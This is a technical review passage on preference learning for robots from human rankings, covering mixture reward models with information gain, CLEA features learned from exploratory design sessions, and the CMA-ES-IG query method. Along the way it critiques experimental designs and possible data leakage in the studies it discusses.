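Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and shares in the mixture, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. $H(x \mid Q)$ is the robot's uncertainty about the ranking it will receive. The other term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew $\theta$. A good query is therefore one whose answer the robot cannot predict but could if it knew what people wanted. If the six motions are identical, both terms are 9.5 bits and the gain is zero.

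The same formula works with a single reward function. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to like speed, like height or have no preference, with the same weights as in the first handover example. It could ask several questions about the three handovers.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if it knew the weights | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all three | 2.50 bits | 2.17 bits | 0.33 bits |
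| Quick or high? | 0.99 bits | 0.79 bits | 0.20 bits |
| High or slow? | 0.93 bits | 0.89 bits | 0.04 bits |

"High or slow?" is a poor question because people who like speed and people who like height both tend to prefer the high handover. Volume removal would still rate it almost as highly as "quick or high?", because the robot can predict its answer only slightly better.

Calculating the gain exactly would mean considering all 720 orders for every set of six. Myers and colleagues rewrite the formula as an average that a program can estimate from samples:

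$$\text{gain}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,x}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(x \mid Q, \theta)}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\big[P(x \mid Q, \theta')\big]}\right]$$

The program draws 100 possible mixtures from its belief and simulates one ranking from each. It then compares each ranking's probability under the mixture that produced it with its average probability under all 100. To find a good query, the program repeatedly replaces one of the six motions with another, mostly keeping changes that increase the gain. It plans only one query ahead, and Myers and colleagues point out that this can lead to a sequence of queries far from the best possible one.

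Information gain also tends to produce questions that people can answer. In the 2021 DemPref experiments, people compared pairs of motions in two simulated tasks and on a real Fetch robot. They rated questions chosen by information gain as significantly easier than those chosen by volume removal (p < 0.005). However, these easier questions can make people think the robot has not learned from their answers.

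### Savings in simulation and with people

Myers and colleagues first checked whether a mixture was necessary. They simulated 100 pairs of people with different weights and had each pair rank 15 random sets of six motions. As the rankings accumulated, the error in the estimated weights fell with a mixture of two reward functions. With a single reward function, the average error rose and the median stayed roughly constant.

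They then compared information gain with random queries, using 75 simulated pairs of people in LunarLander and in the banana task. The main measure was *log-likelihood*, which is higher when the learned mixture assigns more probability to people's answers to new queries. Information gain did significantly better in both tasks. It also significantly reduced the error in the weights in LunarLander, but not in the banana task.

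Another simulation used five reward functions with rankings of six, beyond what the guarantee covers. Information gain again did better than the other ways of choosing queries. Assuming seven reward functions worked about as well as assuming the correct five, and assuming one was the only choice that did significantly worse. This is useful because a robot will rarely know the right number in advance. The method may have worked beyond the guarantee because these rewards depended on only three features, whereas the guarantee allows every motion to have any reward.

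In the LunarLander user study, 24 people ranked clips of a spacecraft. Each query came with one of two instructions: land softly on the pad, or stay in the air as long as possible. A random draw selected one instruction with 60% probability and the other with 40%, and the program had no information about which one the person had seen.

In the Fetch study, 26 people in groups of two ranked videos of a real robot putting the banana on a shelf. The 351 videos varied the shelf, the speed, the grip on the banana and its final position. Each person first filled in a form stating their preferences between the shelves. For each query, a random draw then decided which of the two answered, with one person having a 60% chance and the other 40%.

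Each LunarLander participant and each Fetch group ranked 40 sets of six motions. Of these, 15 were selected using information gain, 15 were random, and 10 were random sets for testing the predictions. The table gives the approximate reduction in the number of rankings needed to match the accuracy of predictions from 15 random sets.

| Task | Who answered | Fewer rankings with information gain |
|---|---|---|
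| LunarLander | 75 simulated pairs | 35% |
| Banana | 75 simulated pairs | 25% |
| LunarLander | 24 people | 35% |
| Banana | 13 groups of two people | 10% |

For the people in the LunarLander study, 9 or 10 well-chosen rankings were as useful as 15 random ones. In the banana task, information gain and random selection finished at a similar level, but learning was significantly faster early on with information gain. Myers and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to an easier task with fewer differences between the motions.

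These savings come from comparing two ways of choosing queries, both of which used rankings of six motions. Nobody in either study answered pairwise questions, so the savings don't show that a robot learns faster from rankings than from pairs.

The evidence that a mixture is needed to model real people's rankings is also weaker than the simulations suggest. Myers and colleagues compared the mixture with a simple method that learned one reward function from each person's favourite motion and ignored how they ranked the other five. The scores below are log-likelihoods, so those closer to zero are better.

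| Task | One reward function, favourites only | Two reward functions, full rankings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | −8.23 | −5.91 | < 0.001 |
| Banana | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, giving all 720 orders the same probability would score −6.58. The simple method therefore did worse than guessing in LunarLander, which makes it easy to beat. The mixture gave people's rankings a typical probability of about 1 in 370 in LunarLander and 1 in 110 in the banana task. In the banana task, where the disagreements were people's own, the mixture was not significantly better than the simple method. The two methods differ in both the number of reward functions and how much of each ranking they use, so fitting one Plackett-Luce model to the full rankings would have been a fairer comparison.

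Good predictions do not prove that the program found the right reward functions either. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) gives an example with two customers and two cars, in which different sets of weights predict exactly the same choices. A carmaker could use either set to predict sales but might draw the wrong conclusions about what customers value. The same problem arises if a robot uses the learned weights to plan new motions. In LunarLander, the researchers knew which instruction came with each ranking, so they could have checked whether the two learned reward functions matched the instructions.

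Myers and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, recording who is answering and fitting each person separately. In the banana study, this would have split each set of 15 rankings into about nine for one person and six for the other. A mixture can use all 15, but fitting it also requires estimating who gave each one. It is still unclear which approach would learn faster for a household robot that can recognise its users.

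## Ranking a search robot's signals

Myers and colleagues could describe each banana video by its shelf, speed and grip. A beep or an animation has no such obvious features, although people's tastes in both differ. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) propose CLEA, a method that learns the features from what people look at while customising a robot. They tested it by asking other people to rank signals and breaking each ranking into pairs.

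### Designing signals for Kuri

The features came from an earlier design study. Dennler, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *The RoSiD Tool*, asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small home robot that would help them find things in a room. Each person designed four signals:

- *Idle* means that the robot is ready for a command.
- *Searching* means that it is looking for something.
- *Has item* means that it is carrying the item and the person can take it.
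- *Has information* means that it has found the item but cannot carry it, so the person should follow.

Each signal combined an animation, a sound and a head movement. People chose from 5,912 animations, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements, using an interface called RoSiD. They could ask it for three options at a time and pick the best or reject all three. They could also search the whole collection by keyword, and RoSiD used their earlier picks to order the results. Most people favoured one method over the other, but the preferred method varied from person to person.

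Afterwards, participants tried out their signals while solving a word search. Some of the words were printed on objects around the room, such as a stapler, so they had to send Kuri to find them. An experimenter controlled the robot.

The session lasted an hour, with no time limit on any signal. People took significantly longer to design the first signal than each of the other three. The order was random and the four kinds of signal took similar amounts of time, so the difference was not due to the first signal being harder to design. Dennler and colleagues conclude that RoSiD is easy to learn. That is plausible, though people may also have sped up because they reused ideas or got tired. Participants gave RoSiD a median usability score of 75 out of 100.

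The study also found that people's tastes overlapped. The researchers grouped the signals that other participants had chosen and drew one suggestion from each group. They measured how close the best of three suggestions came to a person's final choice, using the cosine similarity of the signals' features, which runs from −1 to 1. Suggestions drawn from other people's choices came closer than random ones by 0.117 for animations, 0.141 for sounds and 0.132 for head movements. This measure treats a person's final choice as their preference, and the CLEA study later did the same with rankings.

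### Features from what people explored and ignored

RoSiD described each item with 32 numbers from general-purpose networks, which may have little to do with what people care about in a robot's signal. CLEA instead uses the record of each person's design session. In *Using Exploratory Search to Learn Representations for Human Preferences*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2024) base this approach on the idea that people look closely at options that might suit them and disregard the rest. The program therefore sorts everything a person saw into explored and ignored sets.

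It then draws three items at a time. Two come from the same set and are called the anchor $\xi_A$ and the positive $\xi_P$. The third, the negative $\xi_N$, comes from the other set. A neural network turns each item into a list of features $\Phi(\xi)$, and training minimises

$$\max\Big(0,\; \lVert\Phi(\xi_A)-\Phi(\xi_P)\rVert^2 - \lVert\Phi(\xi_A)-\Phi(\xi_N)\rVert^2 + m\Big)$$

plus the same term with the anchor and the positive swapped. The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least the margin $m$. If the squared distances are 1 to the positive and 0.25 to the negative, and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.85, and training pulls the first two items together and pushes the third away.

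The method's main appeal is that nobody has to label anything, but the labels it infers are rough. A person may ignore one animation because it is ugly and another because it suggests the wrong thing. Half of the draws take the matching pair from the ignored set, so they can treat two such animations as similar. People also overlook animations they would have liked. CLEA relies on these errors averaging out over 25 people and many draws.

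Dennler and colleagues also combined CLEA with two standard methods that learn features without human input. An *autoencoder* is trained to compress an item into a few numbers and rebuild the item from them. A *variational autoencoder* also keeps the numbers close to a bell curve. Examples of similar animations suggest that CLEA helps match pictures by what they show. For an image chosen for "searching", the autoencoders found pictures with a similar square layout, while CLEA found other map-like pictures. The autoencoder sometimes matched pictures by content too, such as one lightbulb with another.

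People might explore more purposefully as they near a final choice, so the researchers tried giving later actions more weight. This made no significant difference to accuracy. In 45 comparisons, a program learned a preference faster with the weighted version 23 times and with the original 22 times.

### Ten rankings per person

A different group of 42 students from the same university provided the rankings. Each student ranked ten sets of five behaviours. A ranking of five contains ten pairs, so each student supplied about 100 pairs. Like T-REX, the program fitted its reward to the pairs as if they were separate answers. But pairs from one ranking overlap, so if a student likes the behaviours about equally, the 100 pairs give only about as much information as 50 separate answers.

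In the fifth and tenth rankings, the person compared winners of earlier rankings, as in a knockout tournament. The behaviour that won the tenth ranking served as the person's "true" preference in later tests.

This is an efficient way to search for a favourite. Eight ordinary rankings can cover 40 behaviours, far more than anyone could put in order at once. But the final winner is compared directly with only a few of them. These rankings produce eight winners, but the last ranking, the tenth, has only five places, so winners from the first half have to win the fifth ranking to reach it. A behaviour from the second half can become the final winner after direct comparison with only eight others. The claim that it beats the remaining 31 assumes transitivity, meaning that a behaviour that beats another winner also beats everything that winner had beaten.

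The rankings cannot test this assumption. A single ranking never contains a cycle, and in a knockout the rankings are linked only through their winners. As long as the ordinary rankings show new behaviours each time, no two behaviours are compared twice and the 100 pairs will contain no cycles, even if the person's preferences contain many. If those preferences are cyclic, the final winner could depend on which behaviours happened to appear together.

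Mistakes matter even if preferences are transitive. Take a person who likes one behaviour much more than the rest, with a reward 2 higher than every other. Under the Plackett-Luce model, that behaviour comes first in a ranking of five with probability

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+4} \approx 0.65$$

The true favourite has a 42% chance of winning the tournament if it appears in the second half, where it must come first twice, and a 27% chance if it appears in the first half, where it must come first three times. More often than not, then, the tournament would pick a different behaviour. People who judge more carefully would do better, but the design doesn't measure how careful they are.

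Changing tastes cause a related problem. If someone comes to prefer quieter sounds halfway through, the tenth ranking offers some protection because they can judge the early winner again, but they can't reconsider a quiet sound that lost in the second ranking.

The design did not include a repeated ranking. Repeating an early set of five in a new layout would have added a tenth to the work and shown how often people reversed their own ordering of a pair. Putting two early losers together again near the end would have tested the same thing with less work.

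### Predicting the remaining pairs

Dennler and colleagues first asked whether the features contained enough information to predict people's preferences. For each person, they trained a small neural network to compute a reward from the features, which stayed fixed. They trained it on 70% of the ranking data and tested it on the other 30%. The table gives the share of test pairs it predicted correctly. In the last column, a network learned each person's reward from the raw animation, sound or movement instead of from features learned beforehand.

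| Kind of signal | CLEA | CLEA with autoencoder | CLEA with variational autoencoder | Raw signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 95.5% | 97.4% | 81.0% | 93.8% |
| Sound | 88.7% | 94.9% | 80.0% | 90.2% |
| Head movement | 97.6% | 97.9% | 93.6% | 56.9% |

For animations, CLEA alone and CLEA with an autoencoder both significantly outperformed every other set of features. For sounds, only CLEA with an autoencoder did, and CLEA alone was slightly less accurate than the network that learned from raw sound. CLEA with a variational autoencoder was the least accurate for both animations and sounds.

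CLEA had no clear advantage for head movements. The methods differed significantly overall (p = 0.008), but no two differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Features from an untrained network with random settings were among the three most accurate sets. The high accuracy for head movements is therefore not evidence that the design sessions taught the program which movements people care about.

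### When training pairs give away test pairs

These percentages are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the 70% was seven whole rankings or 70 individual pairs. If it was individual pairs, some of the test answers could be deduced from the training data. A program that has learned from a person's ranking that A beats B and B beats C can deduce that A beats C. Its test score would then reflect deduction as well as how well it had learned the person's taste.

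We can calculate the size of this leak. If each pair has a 70% chance of going into the training data, the chance that the training pairs imply the order of a test pair depends on how far apart its two behaviours were in the ranking.

| Places apart | Pairs in a ranking of five | Chance that training pairs imply the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 49% |
| 3 | 2 | 77% |
| 4 | 1 | 91% |

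On average, the training pairs would imply 39% of the test pairs. A program that deduced those and guessed the rest would score about 70% without using any features. Holding out whole rankings for testing would lower this score to about 50%.

The leak also hides human error. If someone carelessly ranks a favourite sound last, all four pairs that include it contradict the person's real taste. Some of those pairs will probably be in the training data, and the program can use them to predict the others in a way that matches the mistaken ranking and so counts as correct.

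But this kind of leakage cannot explain all of the accuracy. Two behaviours in neighbouring places rank either both above or both below each of the others, so the remaining pairs can't show which of the two is better. Four of the ten pairs are neighbours, and a program that relied only on the rest of the ranking would have to guess on them, so it could average at most 80%. The best CLEA features reached about 97%.

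That figure is surprising under either division. Even if the network predicted all the non-neighbouring pairs perfectly, it would have to predict more than 92% of neighbouring pairs correctly to reach 97% overall, and neighbouring pairs should be the hardest for people to judge. Either these people ordered close signals very consistently, by a rule that a network could learn from about 70 pairs, or the training and test data overlapped in some further way. Having people repeat their rankings would have helped to decide between these explanations, since a network is unlikely to predict more than 92% of neighbouring pairs correctly for a person who reverses 15% of them on a second attempt.

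Leakage affects the percentages more than the comparisons between methods, because every method was scored on the same test. But it still favours features that make individual behaviours easy to tell apart, whether or not those features reflect people's preferences. This could be one reason random features did so well for head movements. A control program given only the identity of each behaviour, and no features, would measure the leak directly.

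### Alignment with the last winner

The second test measured how quickly a robot could learn a person's preference with CLEA features. Dennler and colleagues used a weighted sum of features and took the final winner's features as the person's "true" weights. They simulated 100 pairwise answers and updated the robot's belief after each one. The alignment score compares the estimated weights with the "true" ones. They summarised it over the whole series of questions, so learning early counts for more.

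They repeated the test with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 features. The table shows the score with 8 features, with the average over all five sizes in brackets.

| Kind of signal | CLEA | CLEA with autoencoder | CLEA with variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | −0.01 (0.18) | 0.44 (0.38) | 0.26 (0.28) |
| Sound | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.34 (0.16) | 0.52 (0.31) |
| Head movement | 0.29 (0.35) | 0.09 (0.27) | 0.00 (0.25) |

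The autoencoder combination worked best for animations, the variational one for sounds, and CLEA alone for head movements. Each outperformed the methods without CLEA, except that CLEA's advantage over a plain autoencoder for head movements was not significant across all sizes. A robot's designer would have to choose a version in advance, and a poor choice could leave the robot with an alignment near zero. Statistical significance also means little in a simulation because, as the researchers point out when comparing weighted and unweighted training, they can run enough trials to make every difference significant.

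CLEA alone predicted 95.5% of the animation pairs but had an alignment of about zero with 8 features. The two tests use different reward functions, and a flexible network can fit patterns that a weighted sum cannot. But the low alignment may also come partly from using a favourite behaviour as a list of weights.

The three handovers show how this can go wrong. If someone's favourite is the slow one, with features (0, 1), the method gives that person weights of (0, 1). The rewards for the quick, high and slow handovers are then 0, 2 and 1, so the high handover scores above the person's favourite. This cannot happen if all the feature vectors have the same length, because any other vector of that length points in a different direction and so gets a lower reward. Even then, a person's favourite does not determine how they would rank the other handovers.

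A feature that barely varies also causes a problem. If every animation has a brightness of about 5, the winner's features will include a large weight for brightness, but comparing animations cannot reveal that weight. The estimate will then differ from the "true" preference however many questions the robot asks. Checking whether the winner's features predicted the person's own ten rankings would show how serious these problems are.

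The simulated answers also come from a single fixed set of weights, so the simulated person's preferences are transitive and stable by construction. Dennler and colleagues also tested the effect of adding random noise to the features, and versions of CLEA were more robust to this noise than the methods without CLEA. The noise represents errors in describing a new behaviour, not a person changing their mind. The alignment results therefore concern how easily a robot can learn from the features and do not show whether it has learned the right thing.

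When the researchers used each method's features to generate signals, people chose a signal generated with CLEA features as their favourite 16 times, significantly more often than chance (p < 0.001). None of the other methods differed significantly from chance. People can still choose a favourite carelessly, but this result uses real people's choices rather than simulated answers, and it does not depend on breaking rankings into pairs. It is the best support for the claim that what people explore reveals something about what other people will like.

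## Ranking handovers and gestures that improve as the person teaches

Someone who spends several minutes teaching a robot expects its suggestions to get better. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual ways of choosing ranking queries either fail to show this progress or produce options too alike to rank. Their algorithm, CMA-ES-IG, combines CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, with information gain. They extended the work in *Improving through Interaction*. Both papers report tests with simulated users and a study in which 14 people ranked handovers by a JACO robot arm and gestures by Blossom, a small tabletop robot.

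### Why informative questions stop looking better

A robot that maximises information gain asks about the preferences it is still unsure of. Suppose it has learned that someone wants fast handovers, but not whether they care about height. A good question then shows handovers that differ in height but have the same speed. That speed can be mediocre, because the robot would learn nothing more by showing fast ones.

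In the extended version, Dennler and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. They assume that each behaviour's list of features has a length of at most 1. The robot is least able to predict a ranking when its current estimate gives all the options the same reward, and it expects fewer mistakes when the options are far apart. If the weights have length 1 and two options both earn a reward of $c$, the greatest possible distance between them is

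$$2\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

This distance is 2 when the reward is 0 and 1.2 when the reward is 0.8. It is zero at the maximum reward of 1, which only one behaviour can earn. Spreading the options out therefore moves their rewards towards 0, halfway between the best and the worst. As the robot's estimate approaches the person's true weights, the person's own reward for every option approaches 0 too.

These options can be hard to rank even when they are easy to tell apart, because the person likes them about equally. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the person would rank them almost at random.

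Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) had already found in *Here's What I've Learned* that informative questions confuse people, although their study used pairs instead of longer rankings. They describe a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To ask about height, the robot may show a motion that fails to stack the dishes, and the person concludes that it still hasn't learned where to stack them.

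In one study by Habibian and colleagues, 10 people taught a Fetch arm this task and could stop when they thought it was ready. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. When it chose questions for information gain, people never became confident in it and answered all 12. Habibian and colleagues' method also favours questions that resemble what the robot has learned, and people taught with this method stopped after about six. In a separate study, 10 other people rated the final behaviours from the two methods about equally (p = 0.233).

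### A search that needs only the order

CMA-ES moves towards whatever the person ranks highly, so its options tend to improve. It keeps a bell-shaped cloud of possible feature lists, described by a mean and a covariance matrix, which records how wide the cloud is in each direction. In each round, it draws some options from the cloud and the person ranks them. The new mean is a weighted average of the best $\mu$ options, as Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out:

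$$m_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the option in place $i$. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and never increase down the list. Hansen suggests keeping about half the options, with weights that fall in equal steps.

The three handovers from before average (1, 1) for speed and height. Suppose the algorithm keeps the top two, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If the person ranks the three "quick, high, slow", the mean moves to (1.67, 0.67), so the next handovers will tend to be faster and lower. The algorithm also stretches the cloud in the directions where it found good options, which speeds up the search.

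CMA-ES uses only the order of the options. *cmaes* (2024), which describes a software library for the method, notes that any change to the reward that preserves the order leaves the search unaffected. This suits human rankings, which don't show how much better one option is than the next. But *LM-CMA* (2015) points out that this protects against noise only if the noise doesn't change the comparisons, and people's ranking mistakes do change them. If the person carelessly ranks the high handover above the quick one, the mean moves to (1.33, 1.33) and the search moves toward higher handovers instead of lower ones.

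A ranking therefore has two separate uses in CMA-ES-IG, and they rest on different assumptions.

| | Estimating the reward | Searching with CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Probability of the order under each set of weights | Each option's place |
| Model of mistakes | Plackett-Luce | None |
| Form of the reward | Weighted sum of features | Any that gives an order |
| Earlier rankings | All count equally | Shape the cloud, but the new mean comes from the latest options |
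| Result | Estimated preference weights | The next options |

Neither use breaks the ranking into pairs. They treat earlier rankings differently, which matters if people change their minds. One of the 10 people who taught Habibian and colleagues' robot to stack dishes changed their mind several times. CMA-ES can adapt to such a change, while the reward estimate averages the old and new preferences.

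Mistakes become more likely as the search narrows, because the options get closer in value. A program can correct for this by averaging repeated measurements, but *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (Wang and Lu, 2026) shows that it needs about four times as many repeats when the gap between two options halves. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but few people would rank the same handovers four times.

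Wang and Lu propose giving each option the average of the weights for all the ranks it might have taken. A Bayesian program could calculate this average from its belief about the rewards. CMA-ES-IG keeps such a belief but doesn't use it this way. In the handover example, a robot certain that the person's weights were (1, 0) would move the mean to (1.41, 0.80), a more cautious step than (1.67, 0.67). Their approach improved results on very noisy optimisation problems, but they did not test it with human rankings.

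### Cluster centres instead of random draws

Plain CMA-ES draws options from a normal distribution, and these often land close to the mean, so Dennler and colleagues expect it to show people options that look alike. With a single feature, the closest two of three random draws are on average 0.45 standard deviations apart. If one standard deviation is worth one unit of reward, a person would correctly order two options that far apart 61% of the time.

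CMA-ES-IG adds a step that spaces the options more evenly. The extended version works as follows:

1. The program draws many feature lists from the CMA-ES cloud.
2. It sorts them into $K$ clusters with K-means, a method that groups points around the nearest centre.
3. It takes the centre of each cluster as an option, and the robot performs the recorded behaviour closest to it.
4. The person ranks the $K$ behaviours.
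5. The program updates its belief about the preference weights with the Plackett-Luce model.
6. It updates the mean and covariance of the cloud from the order, and starts again.

The 2024 version describes the second and third steps as a search for the set with the highest information gain, but in practice it approximates this set with the *medoid*, or most central draw, of each cluster. Neither shortcut uses the robot's belief about the weights. CMA-ES-IG therefore keeps the part of information gain that spreads options out, but loses the part that favours options whose ranking the robot cannot predict.

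How well clustering separates the options depends on how many features they have. The table gives the average distance, in standard deviations, between the closest two of three options. These distances apply when the cloud is equally wide in every direction and the program draws a very large number of points.

| Features | Random draws | Cluster centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
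| 4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Clustering helps a lot with one or two features, but not with the four used for handovers or the six used for gestures in the user study. A cluster centre is an average, and with more features, averaging removes more of the variation between individual draws. Clustering should work better once the search has stretched the cloud, since one or two directions may then contain most of the variation. Dennler and colleagues do not report how far apart the options were in practice, so it is unclear how often this happened.

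### A hundred simulated users

Dennler and colleagues compared CMA-ES-IG with plain CMA-ES and with choosing queries by information gain. They simulated 100 users, each with different preference weights, who ranked 30 sets of four options. All three methods estimated the weights the same way and differed only in the options they showed.

The alignment scores below are averages over the 30 rankings, and the last three columns give the average true reward of the options shown.

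| Features | Alignment: information gain | Alignment: CMA-ES | Alignment: CMA-ES-IG | Reward shown: information gain | Reward shown: CMA-ES | Reward shown: CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.882 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.810 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.606 | 0.692 | 0.718 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.517 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

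Information gain learned the weights significantly more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with 4 and 8 features, and significantly less accurately with 16 and 32. The 2024 version did not test 4 features, where information gain has its clearest advantage in reward accuracy. Dennler and colleagues note that evolutionary searches often do better than Bayesian methods when there are many dimensions. Part of the reason may be that choosing four options with 32 features each means choosing 128 numbers, so the program may not find the most informative set. Information gain also took 6.3 seconds per query with 32 features, compared with about 5 milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG.

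The reward columns confirm the geometric argument. With information gain, the options were at best mediocre on average, no matter how much the robot had learned. CMA-ES-IG showed significantly better options than CMA-ES for every number of features tested.

Dennler and colleagues attribute this advantage over CMA-ES to fewer ranking mistakes. They could have checked this by counting the mistakes, since the correct order is known in simulation, but they report no count. With 8 features, CMA-ES-IG estimated the weights significantly less accurately than CMA-ES (p = 0.007). That is hard to explain if the rankings for CMA-ES-IG contained fewer mistakes, unless they were less informative for some other reason.

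The simulated users also followed the choice model that the robot used to interpret them. Their weights never changed, and their mistakes depended only on differences in reward, so the simulations could not test whether visual similarity causes mistakes. Dennler and colleagues describe CMA-ES-IG as robust to noisy or inconsistent feedback, but they did not vary how noisy the users were. Their sensitivity test varied only the initial width of the cloud.

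They also simulated users for four more realistic tasks, which were landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face and designing its voice. Each task had four features, drawn from a different source each time, such as a random neural network for the spacecraft and hand-picked measurements for the face. On the first three tasks, all the methods had average alignments above 0.9, and CMA-ES-IG's was within 0.015 of information gain's. The average reward of the options CMA-ES-IG offered ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across the four tasks, compared with 0.38 to 0.58 for CMA-ES and about 0 for information gain.

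Dennler and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES-IG was no more than 0.03 worse than the other methods on any task. However, their main text and appendix report different results for voices. The main text gives alignments of 0.801 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.852 for information gain, a gap larger than 0.03, while the appendix gives 0.93 and 0.94.

### Fourteen people and two robots

In the user study, 14 university students aged 19 to 32 each used all three methods on both robots. The JACO arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and Blossom made gestures meant to express happiness, sadness or anger. The participants did not know which method they were using, and the order of the methods varied.

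People ranked three behaviours at a time by dragging boxes into order. They could save one behaviour as a favourite, a feature the researchers added after pilot participants asked for a way to refer back to earlier behaviours. A button labelled "View Predicted Best" showed the behaviour they were predicted to like most.

Each session lasted five minutes. A handover took 9 seconds and a gesture took 5 seconds, so anyone who watched every option in full could complete at most 11 handover rankings or 20 gesture rankings. The simulated users completed 30 rankings.

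After each session, participants rated how much the robot had adapted and how easy it was to use, with four statements for each. After finishing with each robot, they also ranked the three methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst. The results below combine both robots. The ratings run from 0 to 8 in the main text, but the extended version's appendix describes a 7-point scale.

| Measure | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
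|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapted | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Easy to use | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Overall preference | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

People felt that the robot adapted significantly more with CMA-ES-IG than with information gain (p = 0.009) or CMA-ES (p = 0.033). They also preferred it overall to both. They found it significantly easier than CMA-ES (p = 0.016), but not significantly easier than information gain (p = 0.223). Dennler and colleagues report no correction for multiple comparisons, and one could make the differences from CMA-ES non-significant.

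People rated the robot that used information gain as less adaptive, even though they could press a button to see its best guess. This supports the idea that people want to see progress. But if better options were enough to give an impression of progress, plain CMA-ES should also have scored higher than information gain, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.797). Dennler and colleagues suggest that the options from CMA-ES were too similar, so people made more mistakes, which sent the search in the wrong direction. With only 14 participants, the study could also have missed a real difference.

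The study did not measure which method learned people's preferences most accurately, because nobody knew their true weights. In simulation, information gain was the most accurate method with four features, the number used for the handovers. People may therefore have preferred a method that learned their preferences slightly less accurately. The study could have tested whether the difference was noticeable by asking people to compare the final behaviours from all three methods side by side on the same task.

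### Do similar options cause mistakes?

The evidence that similar options cause ranking mistakes is indirect, because it comes from the ratings of ease. None of the four statements is about whether the options were hard to tell apart. One is about how easily the person can get what they want from the robot, and people might agree with it just because the robot showed them better behaviours. Information gain was also not rated significantly easier than plain CMA-ES (p = 0.434), although its options should have been the most distinct.

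Habibian and colleagues' results complicate the claim further, because their participants found questions easier when the method favoured options close to what the robot had learned (p < 0.01), even though such options tend to resemble each other. Some participants said they didn't know what to focus on when one motion got the height wrong and the other failed to stack the dishes. A question may therefore be easiest when its options differ clearly in one respect and match in the others. Cluster centres don't guarantee this, because they can differ in every feature at once.

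Dennler and colleagues report no repeated queries, so we cannot tell how often people would reverse their own rankings. They could test whether similarity causes mistakes by having people rank some of the CMA-ES and CMA-ES-IG sets again, with the boxes in a new order. If it does, people should reverse more pairs in the CMA-ES sets, and most reversals should involve the options that look most alike.

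## Learning from the whole list instead of its pairs

CMA-ES-IG updates its belief about the preference weights using the probability of the whole order, without breaking the ranking into pairs. A program that trains a neural network can also avoid this step by minimising a *list-wise loss*, the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability, instead of the pairwise loss. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes both losses as ways of learning from rankings.

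### Two losses for three behaviours

Suppose a person ranks behaviours A, B and C in that order, and the network currently gives them rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{list}} = -\log\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}+e^{c}} - \log\frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+e^{c}}$$

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}} - \log\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{c}} - \log\frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+e^{c}}$$

The last term is the same in both losses, so they differ only in how they treat the favourite, A. Let $x = e^{b-a}$ and $y = e^{c-a}$. The first pick then adds $\log(1+x+y)$ to the list-wise loss and $\log(1+x+y+xy)$ to the pairwise loss. The extra $xy$ corresponds to A losing to both B and C in separate comparisons. That cannot happen when someone picks one favourite from three, because only one behaviour can come first.

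Training pushes each reward in the direction that lowers the loss, and the gradient sets the size of the push. The table shows the pushes at the start of training, when all three handovers have the same reward.

| Ranking | Loss | Quick | High | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, high, slow | List-wise | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |
| Quick, high, slow | Pairwise | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Quick, slow, high | List-wise | +0.67 | −0.83 | +0.17 |
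| Quick, slow, high | Pairwise | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| High, quick, slow | List-wise | +0.17 | +0.67 | −0.83 |
| High, quick, slow | Pairwise | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Under both losses, swapping the last two handovers lowers the push on the high handover by 1, raises the push on the slow one by 1, and leaves the push on the quick one unchanged. This holds for any rewards and any length of list, because the swap only reverses the final choice, which is a Bradley-Terry comparison under both losses.

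Swapping the first two again changes the pairwise pushes by 1, but it changes the list-wise pushes by only 0.5, or by 0.25 in a list of five equally liked behaviours. Coming first out of five is weak evidence against any one rival, whereas the last choice compares two behaviours directly. This could be a drawback with people who choose their favourite carefully and then rush the rest, since the list-wise loss is most sensitive to the part they rushed.

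### What the list-wise loss still assumes

The list-wise loss removes only one of the six assumptions behind the pairwise reduction, that people make independent errors on each pair. It gives cycles zero probability. If the Plackett-Luce model is right, a robot using this loss can also calculate its uncertainty without correcting for overlapping pairs.

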